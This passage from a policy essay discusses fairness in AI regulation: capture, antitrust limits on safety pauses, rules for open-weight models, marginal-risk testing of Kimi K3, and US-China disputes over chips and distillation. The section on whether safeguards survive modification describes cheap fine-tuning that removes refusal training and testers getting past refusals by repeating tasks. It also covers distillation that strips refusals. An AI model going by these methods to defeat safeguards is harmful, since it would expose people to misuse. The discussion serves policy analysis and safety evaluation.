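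Most of the experts feared weak rules or no rules at all. Only three interviews mentioned companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of these the expert doubted that it was happening. One said AI companies weren't yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they hadn't yet made their products into successful businesses. The other said such barriers make no difference when a training run costs a billion dollars. But a former congressional staff member described how large companies can use regulation to hurt rivals, by getting their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

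This is a small sample of opinions from before SB 53, and one of the reasons no longer holds. According to Kahn, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, so the leading developers now have profitable businesses to protect. The argument from training costs has held up better.

Later events fit the experts' main fear. Before SB 53 passed, legislators dropped its requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also cut its penalties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies may have made the rules too weak to protect the public without making them burdensome for start-ups. A weak rule can even help a trailing developer while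 leaving people less protected from harm its models might cause.

Trailing developers lobby too. Two experts independently told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former senior official and co-founder of the French start-up Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Anyone who distrusts a rule because a leading developer lobbied for it has the same reason to distrust an exemption sought by a trailing one.

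A company's influence over the first draft of a law is harder to judge. In 2026 OpenAI published a complete federal framework that would put several states' requirements into national law and override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that most of the early commentary was about why OpenAI had written it. A single national law could help start-ups, which can least afford to follow fifty different ones. It could also set weak requirements that states may not strengthen. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies for advice, and those companies have their own interests in the result. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and finding independent funding for AI research. Either would let officials check a company's draft rather than guess at its motives.

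### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance that often lies behind regulation. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this account to AI, describing sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups as the bootleggers.

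The account is useful because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Many people at a leading laboratory may sincerely fear its technology, while its investors would welcome less competition. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving away open-weight models when LeCun made his first accusation. Wei and colleagues list both men's statements among accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser.

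A backer's motive doesn't determine whether a rule is sound, because the same text has the same effects whoever supports it. But knowing the motive helps critics decide which parts of a rule to check, because self-interested backers tend to influence its details more than its stated purpose. In 1977, for example, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in a way that led regulators to require sulphur-removal equipment at new coal-fired power stations. Some stations could have cut their emissions more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Cleaner air was a good aim, but the requirement also protected eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers.

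Critics of an AI rule should apply the same check by asking whether another rule would make people about as safe while doing less harm to smaller developers. SB 53's lighter duties pass fairly well. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training would do worse if tests before release could catch the same dangers. A trailing developer that can describe a less harmful rule that is about as safe has a far better objection than one that only points out who supports the existing proposal.

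### When an agreement to slow down works like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell or keep prices high. An agreement among leading laboratories to slow down could have a similar effect. Suppose two leading laboratories would each spend $2 billion on a new model, mainly to win customers from each other, and end up with the same market shares as before. If they agree to wait a year, each saves $2 billion that year, and customers go without the better models. Both laboratories would gain from this agreement even if AI posed no danger.

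American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a pause in which laboratories tell one another when a model fails a safety threshold and all stop until they have reduced the risk. He thinks this may be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an illegal restriction on output. Even a small chance of losing such a case may deter companies from agreeing to a pause.

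Antitrust law treats some routes to a slowdown differently from others. A company that decides by itself to pause, as OpenAI did in August, has made no agreement with a competitor. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their rivals. The leaders therefore have a legal reason, besides the need for a neutral referee, to ask the government to pace development. For the same reason, antitrust law offers trailing developers little protection against regulatory capture.

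Felstead proposes several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits the damages they can award, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could amend it to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, provided that the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. A second law could protect the sharing of safety information, as a 2015 law does for information about cybersecurity threats. Without waiting for Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Laboratories could also ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out.

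These conditions would protect trailing developers as well as customers. Companies would struggle to use a temporary pause as cover for saving money if it began only when a model failed a published test. The exemption should also be limited to the pause, so that companies can't use the same meetings to discuss prices, customers or chip purchases. Reviewers should also hear from developers outside the agreement, who have the most to lose from a disguised cartel and so the best reason to expose one.

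The leaders save billions by pausing and could use some of that money to compensate a trailing laboratory, so they have less excuse for offering it nothing. But if a pause reduces the risk of a catastrophe, the leaders' savings don't justify the laboratory's refusal to join.

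## Open-weight developers and rules that fall unequally

Suppose a law requires every developer of a powerful model to test it before release, monitor its users, repair safeguards that fail, and withdraw the model if a regulator orders it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can do all of this, but a company that publishes the weights can fully carry out only the testing.

| Duty | Hosted service | Published weights |
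|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Possible | Possible |
| Monitor users | Possible | Possible only for people who use the developer's own hosted copy |
| Repair safeguards | The repair reaches every user at once | The developer can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | Impossible once others have copies |

The duty to withdraw a model would therefore work as a ban on open weights even if the law never mentioned them. It would also mostly affect trailing developers. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the most capable models in its hacking tests have always been closed.

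### When an unequal burden is unfair

Open-weight developers choose how to release their models, whereas start-ups can't help being small. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up many of the developer's means of stopping misuse. A rule that burdens open-weight developers more heavily is not unfair in itself if the extra burden reflects greater danger.

A law becomes unfair to open-weight developers if it requires one way of reducing risk and ignores others that work as well. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly chance of serious misuse of up to 1 in 1,000 for any model. A hosted model would carry a chance of 10 in 1,000 without monitoring, but monitoring removes nine-tenths of that, so the model just meets the limit. An open model with the same abilities fails because its developer can't monitor its use, and the developer has no grounds to call the limit unfair. But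 if another developer gets the chance down to 1 in 1,000 without monitoring, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, its open model is as safe as the hosted one. A law that required monitoring would still forbid it.

The regulator should also count the ways closed models can fail. If the possible theft of the hosted model's weights adds another 1 in 1,000 to its risk, that model is over the limit too. Open-weight developers can fairly object to a test that credits closed rivals for their safeguards but leaves out theft.

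### Kimi K3 and the fear of a ban

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model further narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. Within days Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the model's weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). This was useful to a company short of chips because other companies could now run the model themselves.

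Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered several restrictions, including adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use those laboratories' models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these restrictions. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

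The industry replied with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July that also defended distillation. The signers conceded that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Many signers were not trailing developers. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, so all four earn money from open models whoever makes them. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, signed later, but Anthropic did not sign.

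Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He said the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

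Amodei's denial and the unnamed source's account can both be true, because the source did not say which laboratories had lobbied for a ban. Sacks's accusation therefore needs better evidence before it counts against Anthropic. But a mandatory test can work like a ban if its pass mark is set for developers who can monitor their users. Amodei rightly wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, but open-weight developers would have good reason to ask who sets the pass mark.

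Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a newspaper article on 28 July and a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. He argued that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and warned that delaying American releases by even a month could end the country's lead.

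*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the ban had not come by mid-October. The White House's voluntary review of new models treated open models more lightly than closed ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies could submit closed models for review, and that the framework would not restrict open models after their release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought this could help Chinese open-source companies. Under this framework, closed developers had more reason than open ones to complain of unequal treatment.

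### What openness offers, and who bears its costs

The strongest argument for open models is that they increase competition. AISI compared what an open and a closed model cost to run on tasks that both could solve every time. The Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Banning cheap open models would remove a lot of pressure on the leaders' prices. But cheap open models also save attackers money. One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and $85 with Anthropic's.

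Users also gain control, because a company that runs its own copy of a model keeps its data in-house, and no supplier can change or discontinue that copy. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

The letter's signers argued that openness improves safety because many outsiders can find a model's faults, as they do with open-source software. They have a point, since some of AISI's own safety research needs access to weights, and Zuckerberg pointed out that Hugging Face had relied on open models when it dealt with its security incident. But the comparison with software works better for finding faults than for fixing them, because a web server's owner wants to install a security fix, while someone misusing a model has no wish to install better safeguards.

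Poorer countries can adapt an open model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, but they still need computers to run it. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so most small institutions can't run it unless somebody hosts it for them. Models that run on a laptop may be more useful to these users, and they are also the least likely to be dangerous. A blanket ban on open models would therefore hurt these users much more than a limit on only the most capable ones would.

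Some of the harm from a dangerous open-weight release falls on people who had no say in it. For example, a hospital with outdated computers could have its network attacked with a model it may not even use. The victims of a hosted model's misuse had no say either, but the developer can cut off the attacker.

Zuckerberg answers that the hospital will have powerful AI too. His comparison with lawyers suits a courtroom, where both sides argue the same case under the same rules. But the hospital has to find and fix its security holes before an attacker uses one, so equal access protects it only if it can repair its systems quickly. Biology looks worse for defenders. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it could take years. He presented this as a question to settle by testing, which seems right, since neither he nor the letter's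 signers had shown which side gains more from wide access.

### The marginal-risk test

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to narrow this disagreement in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much danger an open release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An assessor starts with a specific threat, such as attacks on company networks, and works out the existing risk and defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of what the release would add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

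Kimi K3 shows how this might work. UK AISI and CAISI tested it before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best earlier open model at hacking was GLM-5.2, also Chinese. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and K3 reached step 17. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and K3 scored 32%. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

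K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, although the simulation had no active defenders. K3 therefore added a real but limited danger. An attacker can try again after a failure, and if each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

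How much K3 adds depends on the baseline. The better baseline is what an attacker can get without anyone watching. In July 2026 that was GLM-5.2, unless the attacker had a reliable way around the closed models' safeguards. K3 adds nothing compared with the best closed models, which reached step 28.5 on average, but the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions keep on.

A series of small gains can also add up to a large one. K3 went six steps further than GLM-5.2. Two more releases with the same gain would take open models to step 29, slightly beyond the best closed models of July, and each developer could say it had added only six steps. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every release with the models available at the start of that year and setting a limit on total danger that no series of releases may exceed.

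AISI found that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If other open models will soon have the same ability, holding one back gains only a few months. But defenders can use those months to fix their systems, so a delay may be worthwhile even when a permanent ban would achieve little more.

The test is good for developers that are well behind. If an open model is weaker at every dangerous task than models anyone can already download, publishing it adds almost no risk, so the model should pass quickly.

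### Do safeguards survive modification?

Developers of open models train them to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain them to comply. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish describe spending less than $200 to retrain Meta's models. Afterwards, the largest refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two tests. Three years later, AISI still describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights.

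The safeguards on recent models may do little to stop attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past the refusals just by repeating the task a few times.

Removing dangerous knowledge before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted relearning this material through up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering may also be less useful against hacking, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skills as repairing one.

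Until such methods improve, testers should assume that an attacker will have an open model's full abilities, and so test it with its refusals removed. That is stricter than testing a hosted model with its safeguards on, but in both cases testers would be examining what an attacker could use.

### Meta's record

An open-weight developer with a sincere objection to unfair terms would accept the same test as its closed rivals and keep releasing its weights even when that became expensive. Meta's record is mixed on both points.

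In his essay, Zuckerberg proposes that leading laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can secure important systems early. Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. Before publishing Muse Glimmer, a small open model, Meta assessed it under its own safety framework and rated the main risks moderate or lower, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*. These are real precautions, but none lets anyone outside Meta stop a release. Zuckerberg rejected a "rigid process and review timeline" for both closed and open models because of the delay it would cause, so his objection to mandatory tests is mostly about speed rather than unequal treatment.

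The essay is weakest on biological weapons. Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. A developer can do that with a hosted model, but with an open model it can adjust only the next release.

Meta's openness has also changed with its business. It began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg explained that this did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. By July 2025, he was saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, according to Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025). Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot. With its successor, Muse Spark 1.1,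 Meta charged for access to its models for the first time, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Meta promised in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta did so on 15 October, releasing the model as Muse Spark Open and calling it the best American open model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But three days earlier, Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without publishing its weights. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that Meta itself ranked the open model below Muse Wonder.

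Meta seems to sell its best model and give away the next best. This doesn't show what Meta would do in the lead, because its models were still behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But having something to sell was enough for Meta to close its best model without being ahead.

There are more innocent explanations. Zuckerberg had cited safety in 2025, before the change. Meta said in April that it hoped to open later versions, and the August essay gave its new AI division being "up and running" as the reason for resuming open releases. A company that spends billions on a model is also entitled to charge for it. Paid access is compatible with the main argument of Zuckerberg's essay, which is about how many people can use powerful AI, though it gives users less of the control that Meta praised when it signed the July letter. Opening an older model after a newer one has gone on sale may also be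 sensible, because the company has had months to watch how people misuse the older one.

The safety explanation is hard to reconcile with the essay, which warns that restricting what people can use leads to centralisation. If Meta closed its best models because they were dangerous, it has accepted the reasoning it criticises in others. If it closed them for money, openness is a business strategy that it may drop again. Meta could resolve much of the doubt about its motives by publishing a rule in advance, such as opening each model a year after release if it passes an outside test. Doubts about Meta do not discredit the same objections from a university or a small laboratory that has never sold access to its models.

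### Objections to bans and objections to tests

Open-weight developers have a good case against a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Amodei, a leading advocate of tests, agrees that the ban would not stop attackers. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, adds that it would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. A company that resists the ban isn't free-riding, because the ban would produce hardly any safety for the company to benefit from.

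In November the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This too would single out models by origin, so a harmless Chinese model would carry the same stigma as a dangerous one.

A ban on all open weights would be worse because it would also cover models too weak to help an attacker, which Amodei himself calls a public good. This objection doesn't apply to a ban on publishing a specific model that has failed a fair test. Its developer could still offer it as a monitored hosted service, and publish the weights later if the danger passes.

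The fact that developers can't recall an open model is the main reason to test it before release, not an objection to testing. The July letter asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That request is reasonable if a harmful test result counts as a demonstration, but protection would come too late if regulators had to wait for victims.

Cost is a weak objection to testing the largest models before releasing their weights. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service on 16 July, the testers published their first results on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. A full assessment would take longer, because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the testers run only some of their evaluations. But a developer can sell hosted access while it waits, and existing laws exempt most small developers from the heavier duties.

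American developers have a better argument when their foreign rivals escape the test. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that domestic rules penalising open weights would let other countries lead in open models. If K3 is available to everyone, blocking a weaker American model doesn't protect anyone. The argument fails if the American model would give attackers something K3 can't, because blocking it could still prevent harm that K3's release hasn't already caused.

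Developers may also refuse a badly designed test, such as one that requires monitoring regardless of how dangerous the model is, has no deadline, lets their closed competitors set the pass mark, or gives a developer that fails no chance to fix the model and try again. A regulator can meet these objections. If it does, a developer whose model is more dangerous than anything already public can't cite unfair terms as a reason to keep refusing.

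## Chinese developers and the Chinese government

Chinese laboratories had been under American chip controls for more than three years when Anthropic proposed a pause in June 2026. Many Chinese critics therefore see the calls for restraint as one more way to hold China back. Their American opponents reply that Chinese laboratories copy American models and test their own too little. Good evidence supports both complaints.

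### What officials, scholars and companies object to

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. On its face, this is a rejection of chip controls. But the government also called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk.

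Chinese officials have continued to make the first complaint. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the US government in October of "overstretching the concept of national security". The immediate dispute concerned American universities' ties to Chinese institutions on a Pentagon list and extended well beyond AI.

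The Communist Party's newspaper had made the same argument about AI in June. People's Daily Online (2026) quoted Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, who said that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to justify containing China. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, said that the abuse of "security" has severely damaged the trust that countries need to cooperate on safety standards and risk assessment. The newspaper chose its experts to support its line, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think. The article appeared three weeks after Anthropic's pause proposal and didn't discuss it.

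Scholars at Fudan University did discuss it, and their best objections concern trust. Anthropic's two red lines on military use rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the scholars observe that these mainly protect people in the United States. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese laboratory that paused would be relying on the word of a company that was helping a rival country's intelligence agency prepare attacks. The scholars add that the Pentagon agreed in May to run AI from eight technology companies on classified networks, which outsiders would struggle to inspect.

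Their other objections are weaker. They warn that a pause would raise barriers to new companies and extend Anthropic's advantage, but they don't distinguish a freeze from a common ceiling, and a ceiling would let followers catch up. They also argue that AI development is too widely spread for any pause to cover everyone, but that objection would apply to every pause, however fair. They name no terms that China should accept.

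In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), the Fudan professor Cai Cuihong suggested that China and the United States keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, develop common methods for testing dangerous models, notify each other of serious accidents and agree not to use AI against hospitals or power grids. Cai thought cooperation on core model capability and advanced chips unlikely in the near term. A cap on training or capability would fall in that area.

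Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University took a similar view in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). Xiao listed loss of control and biological misuse among the dangers of frontier AI and said the two leading AI powers share a responsibility to cooperate on them. Xiao proposed common safety standards and crisis communication, but not a slowdown.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yi Zeng, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. The Fudan scholars point out that Dario Amodei did not sign the letter.

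Chinese companies have talked more about chips than about pacing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He also said that China should gradually become a contributor to innovation instead of free-riding on other countries' work. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* supports his complaint about chips, finding that six leading Chinese companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

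### The security case for keeping China behind

Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a detailed case for slowing China down, three weeks before it proposed a pause. The paper compares a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, with the lead growing, to one in which the two countries are almost level. Anthropic wanted the US government to bring about the first by tightening chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad.

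Anthropic's first concern in the paper is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited what they could do. AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and to China's sale of such technology to other autocratic governments.

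The military argument is that even a short lead matters, because within weeks an army could be using a model's new ability to find software flaws or direct a swarm of drones. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself, the Chinese government would have had it before American companies could repair their systems.

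Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer. When two countries are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A country that is far ahead has time to be careful and is in a stronger position to bargain over safety.

Chip controls are the obvious means because China can't yet make enough good chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that stronger controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That advantage would grow, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and so find better training methods. In testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most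 significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap.

The existing controls do not fully block China's access to advanced chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because US rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China also buys large numbers of advanced chips lawfully.

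Much of this case is sound. Fairness does not require a government to sell a rival's army the means to attack it. Because the Chinese government can compel Chinese companies to cooperate with it, civilian buyers are hard to separate from military ones, and even a blameless company may have to go without chips.

The claim that a lead brings caution is less secure. In September the US Treasury Secretary refused a pause while saying that the United States was ahead. Anthropic could answer that the lead was still too short to feel safe. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months in late November, well below Anthropic's goal. But a country that feels unsafe with a nine-month lead may still feel unsafe with an eighteen-month lead.

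### An invitation to stay second

The difficulty comes when the same people ask China to restrain itself too. In his September essay, Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the chip controls, and he praised pacing for preserving the American lead. From Beijing, this looks like a request to help guarantee its own second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China will reject any pacing deal that makes its second place permanent.

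If all developers accept a common ceiling on capability, the leader can't keep a permanent lead, because followers catch up while it waits at the ceiling. An American negotiator can offer China a lasting ceiling or try to keep the United States ahead, but can't honestly promise both.

The security case may not require a permanent lead in capability. If both countries stopped at the same capability level but the United States had 11 times the computing power, it could run roughly 11 times as many copies of its model. That would matter a great deal in defending networks or directing drones, so the United States could keep an important military advantage under a common ceiling. Chinese negotiators would dislike this too, but it is a much smaller demand than asking Chinese laboratories to stay two years behind permanently.

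Promoting American AI abroad is harder to defend on security grounds than the other two policies in Anthropic's paper, chip controls and measures against distillation. Those restrict what a rival can build, whereas export promotion is partly meant to win sales for American companies. In Anthropic's preferred future, Chinese AI companies don't compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The US government has an export programme with a similar aim. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that the programme almost entirely excludes Chinese technology and that companies with majority Chinese ownership can't take part. Anthropic argues that countries which depend on Chinese systems give Beijing influence over them. That is a real concern, but it also applies to dependence on American systems, and keeping a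 Chinese company out of the Brazilian market doesn't make any model safer.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A threat might produce an agreement faster than an argument about fairness would. But if China signed because of the threat, that wouldn't show that the terms were fair, and China would have a reason to cheat once it could withstand the threat.

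Employees of Chinese companies also seem to have been unable to sign the July statement. The statement's website calls for an "international effort" and describes the pressure on each company and each country. But according to a summary of a video by the YouTube commentator Theo, the site also said that the organisers had decided "to not accept signatories from Chinese companies at this time". The summary gives no reason, and there may have been innocent ones. The request was addressed to the US government, which might have ignored a petition with Chinese signatures, and Chinese employees might have got into trouble at home for signing. The organisers did, however, accept signatures from employees of European companies such as Mistral. If the summary is right, the absence of Chinese names is not evidence that Chinese researchers oppose pacing.

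Exclusion has also affected research. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tied paper submissions to US sanctions in its 23 March handbook. Two days later the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. The federation acted as an objector, because it named the rule it opposed, acted openly and gave up something its members valued.

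China therefore has a legitimate objection to a pause that comes with controls designed to keep it behind indefinitely. That objection would excuse refusing to sign, but it wouldn't excuse a Chinese laboratory that released a dangerous model untested, since the people at risk did not write the export rules. A shortage of chips is at most a partial excuse. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. Supporters of the chip controls should count this among the controls' drawbacks, but the laboratories also chose how to divide the chips they had.

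### Distillation as free-riding

Anthropic published the accusation with the most detailed figures, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had trained their own models on the answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

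The figures count exchanges, not how much the companies gained from them. A few thousand well-chosen answers to hard problems may improve a model more than a million routine ones. Anthropic's May paper also cites some support from the Chinese side. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that saves companies from building their own sources of data.

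DeepSeek had denied a similar charge in 2025. When it published its R1 model in *Nature*, it told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its training data came from the web and so included some AI-written text. This denial did not address Anthropic's later accusation about Claude. People's Daily Online mentioned that accusation in June, putting "illegally" in quotation marks, but did not dispute the numbers.

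Defenders of distillation also make the broader argument that it belongs to "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", in the words of the open letter that Willison describes. The leading developers belong to that tradition too, since they trained their models on enormous quantities of other people's writing. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly half a million books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

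The judge in the lawsuit ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, learning from another model's answers may be acceptable, while opening thousands of false accounts to get them is not. The counter-charge shows that Anthropic has no standing to treat all uncompensated learning as theft, but the false accounts were still dishonest.

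Anthropic wrote that distillation lets Chinese laboratories "free-ride" on decades of research and billions of dollars of American investment. This is accurate in the everyday sense, because the laboratories benefit from the research without paying for it. It is less accurate under the principle of fair play, because American companies did that research to sell products, not as members of a shared scheme, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Jones, the man who takes water from his neighbours' well at night, could have contributed his share, but there is no share for a Chinese laboratory to contribute. Its wrong is closer to fraud, and the remedies are lawsuits and better account checks.

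Free-riding on investment is also different from free-riding on restraint. A laboratory that distils a rival's model and then tests the result thoroughly takes something from the rival but puts nobody else in danger. Distillation mainly helps a follower approach the model it copies and is much less useful for overtaking it. If all developers were bound by the same limit, distillation would therefore bring Chinese laboratories to that limit sooner but not past it.

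Distillation threatens safety when the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. A laboratory can collect Claude's answers to programming questions and leave out its refusals to write attack code. If it then publishes the weights, it releases abilities that Anthropic had kept behind monitoring. The charge of free-riding is much more convincing in that case, because the laboratory benefits from American caution while undoing it.

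### How Chinese laboratories test their models

American critics also say that Chinese laboratories take too few precautions. According to Anthropic's paper, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A laboratory may test without publishing, but outsiders then have no reason to rely on its tests.

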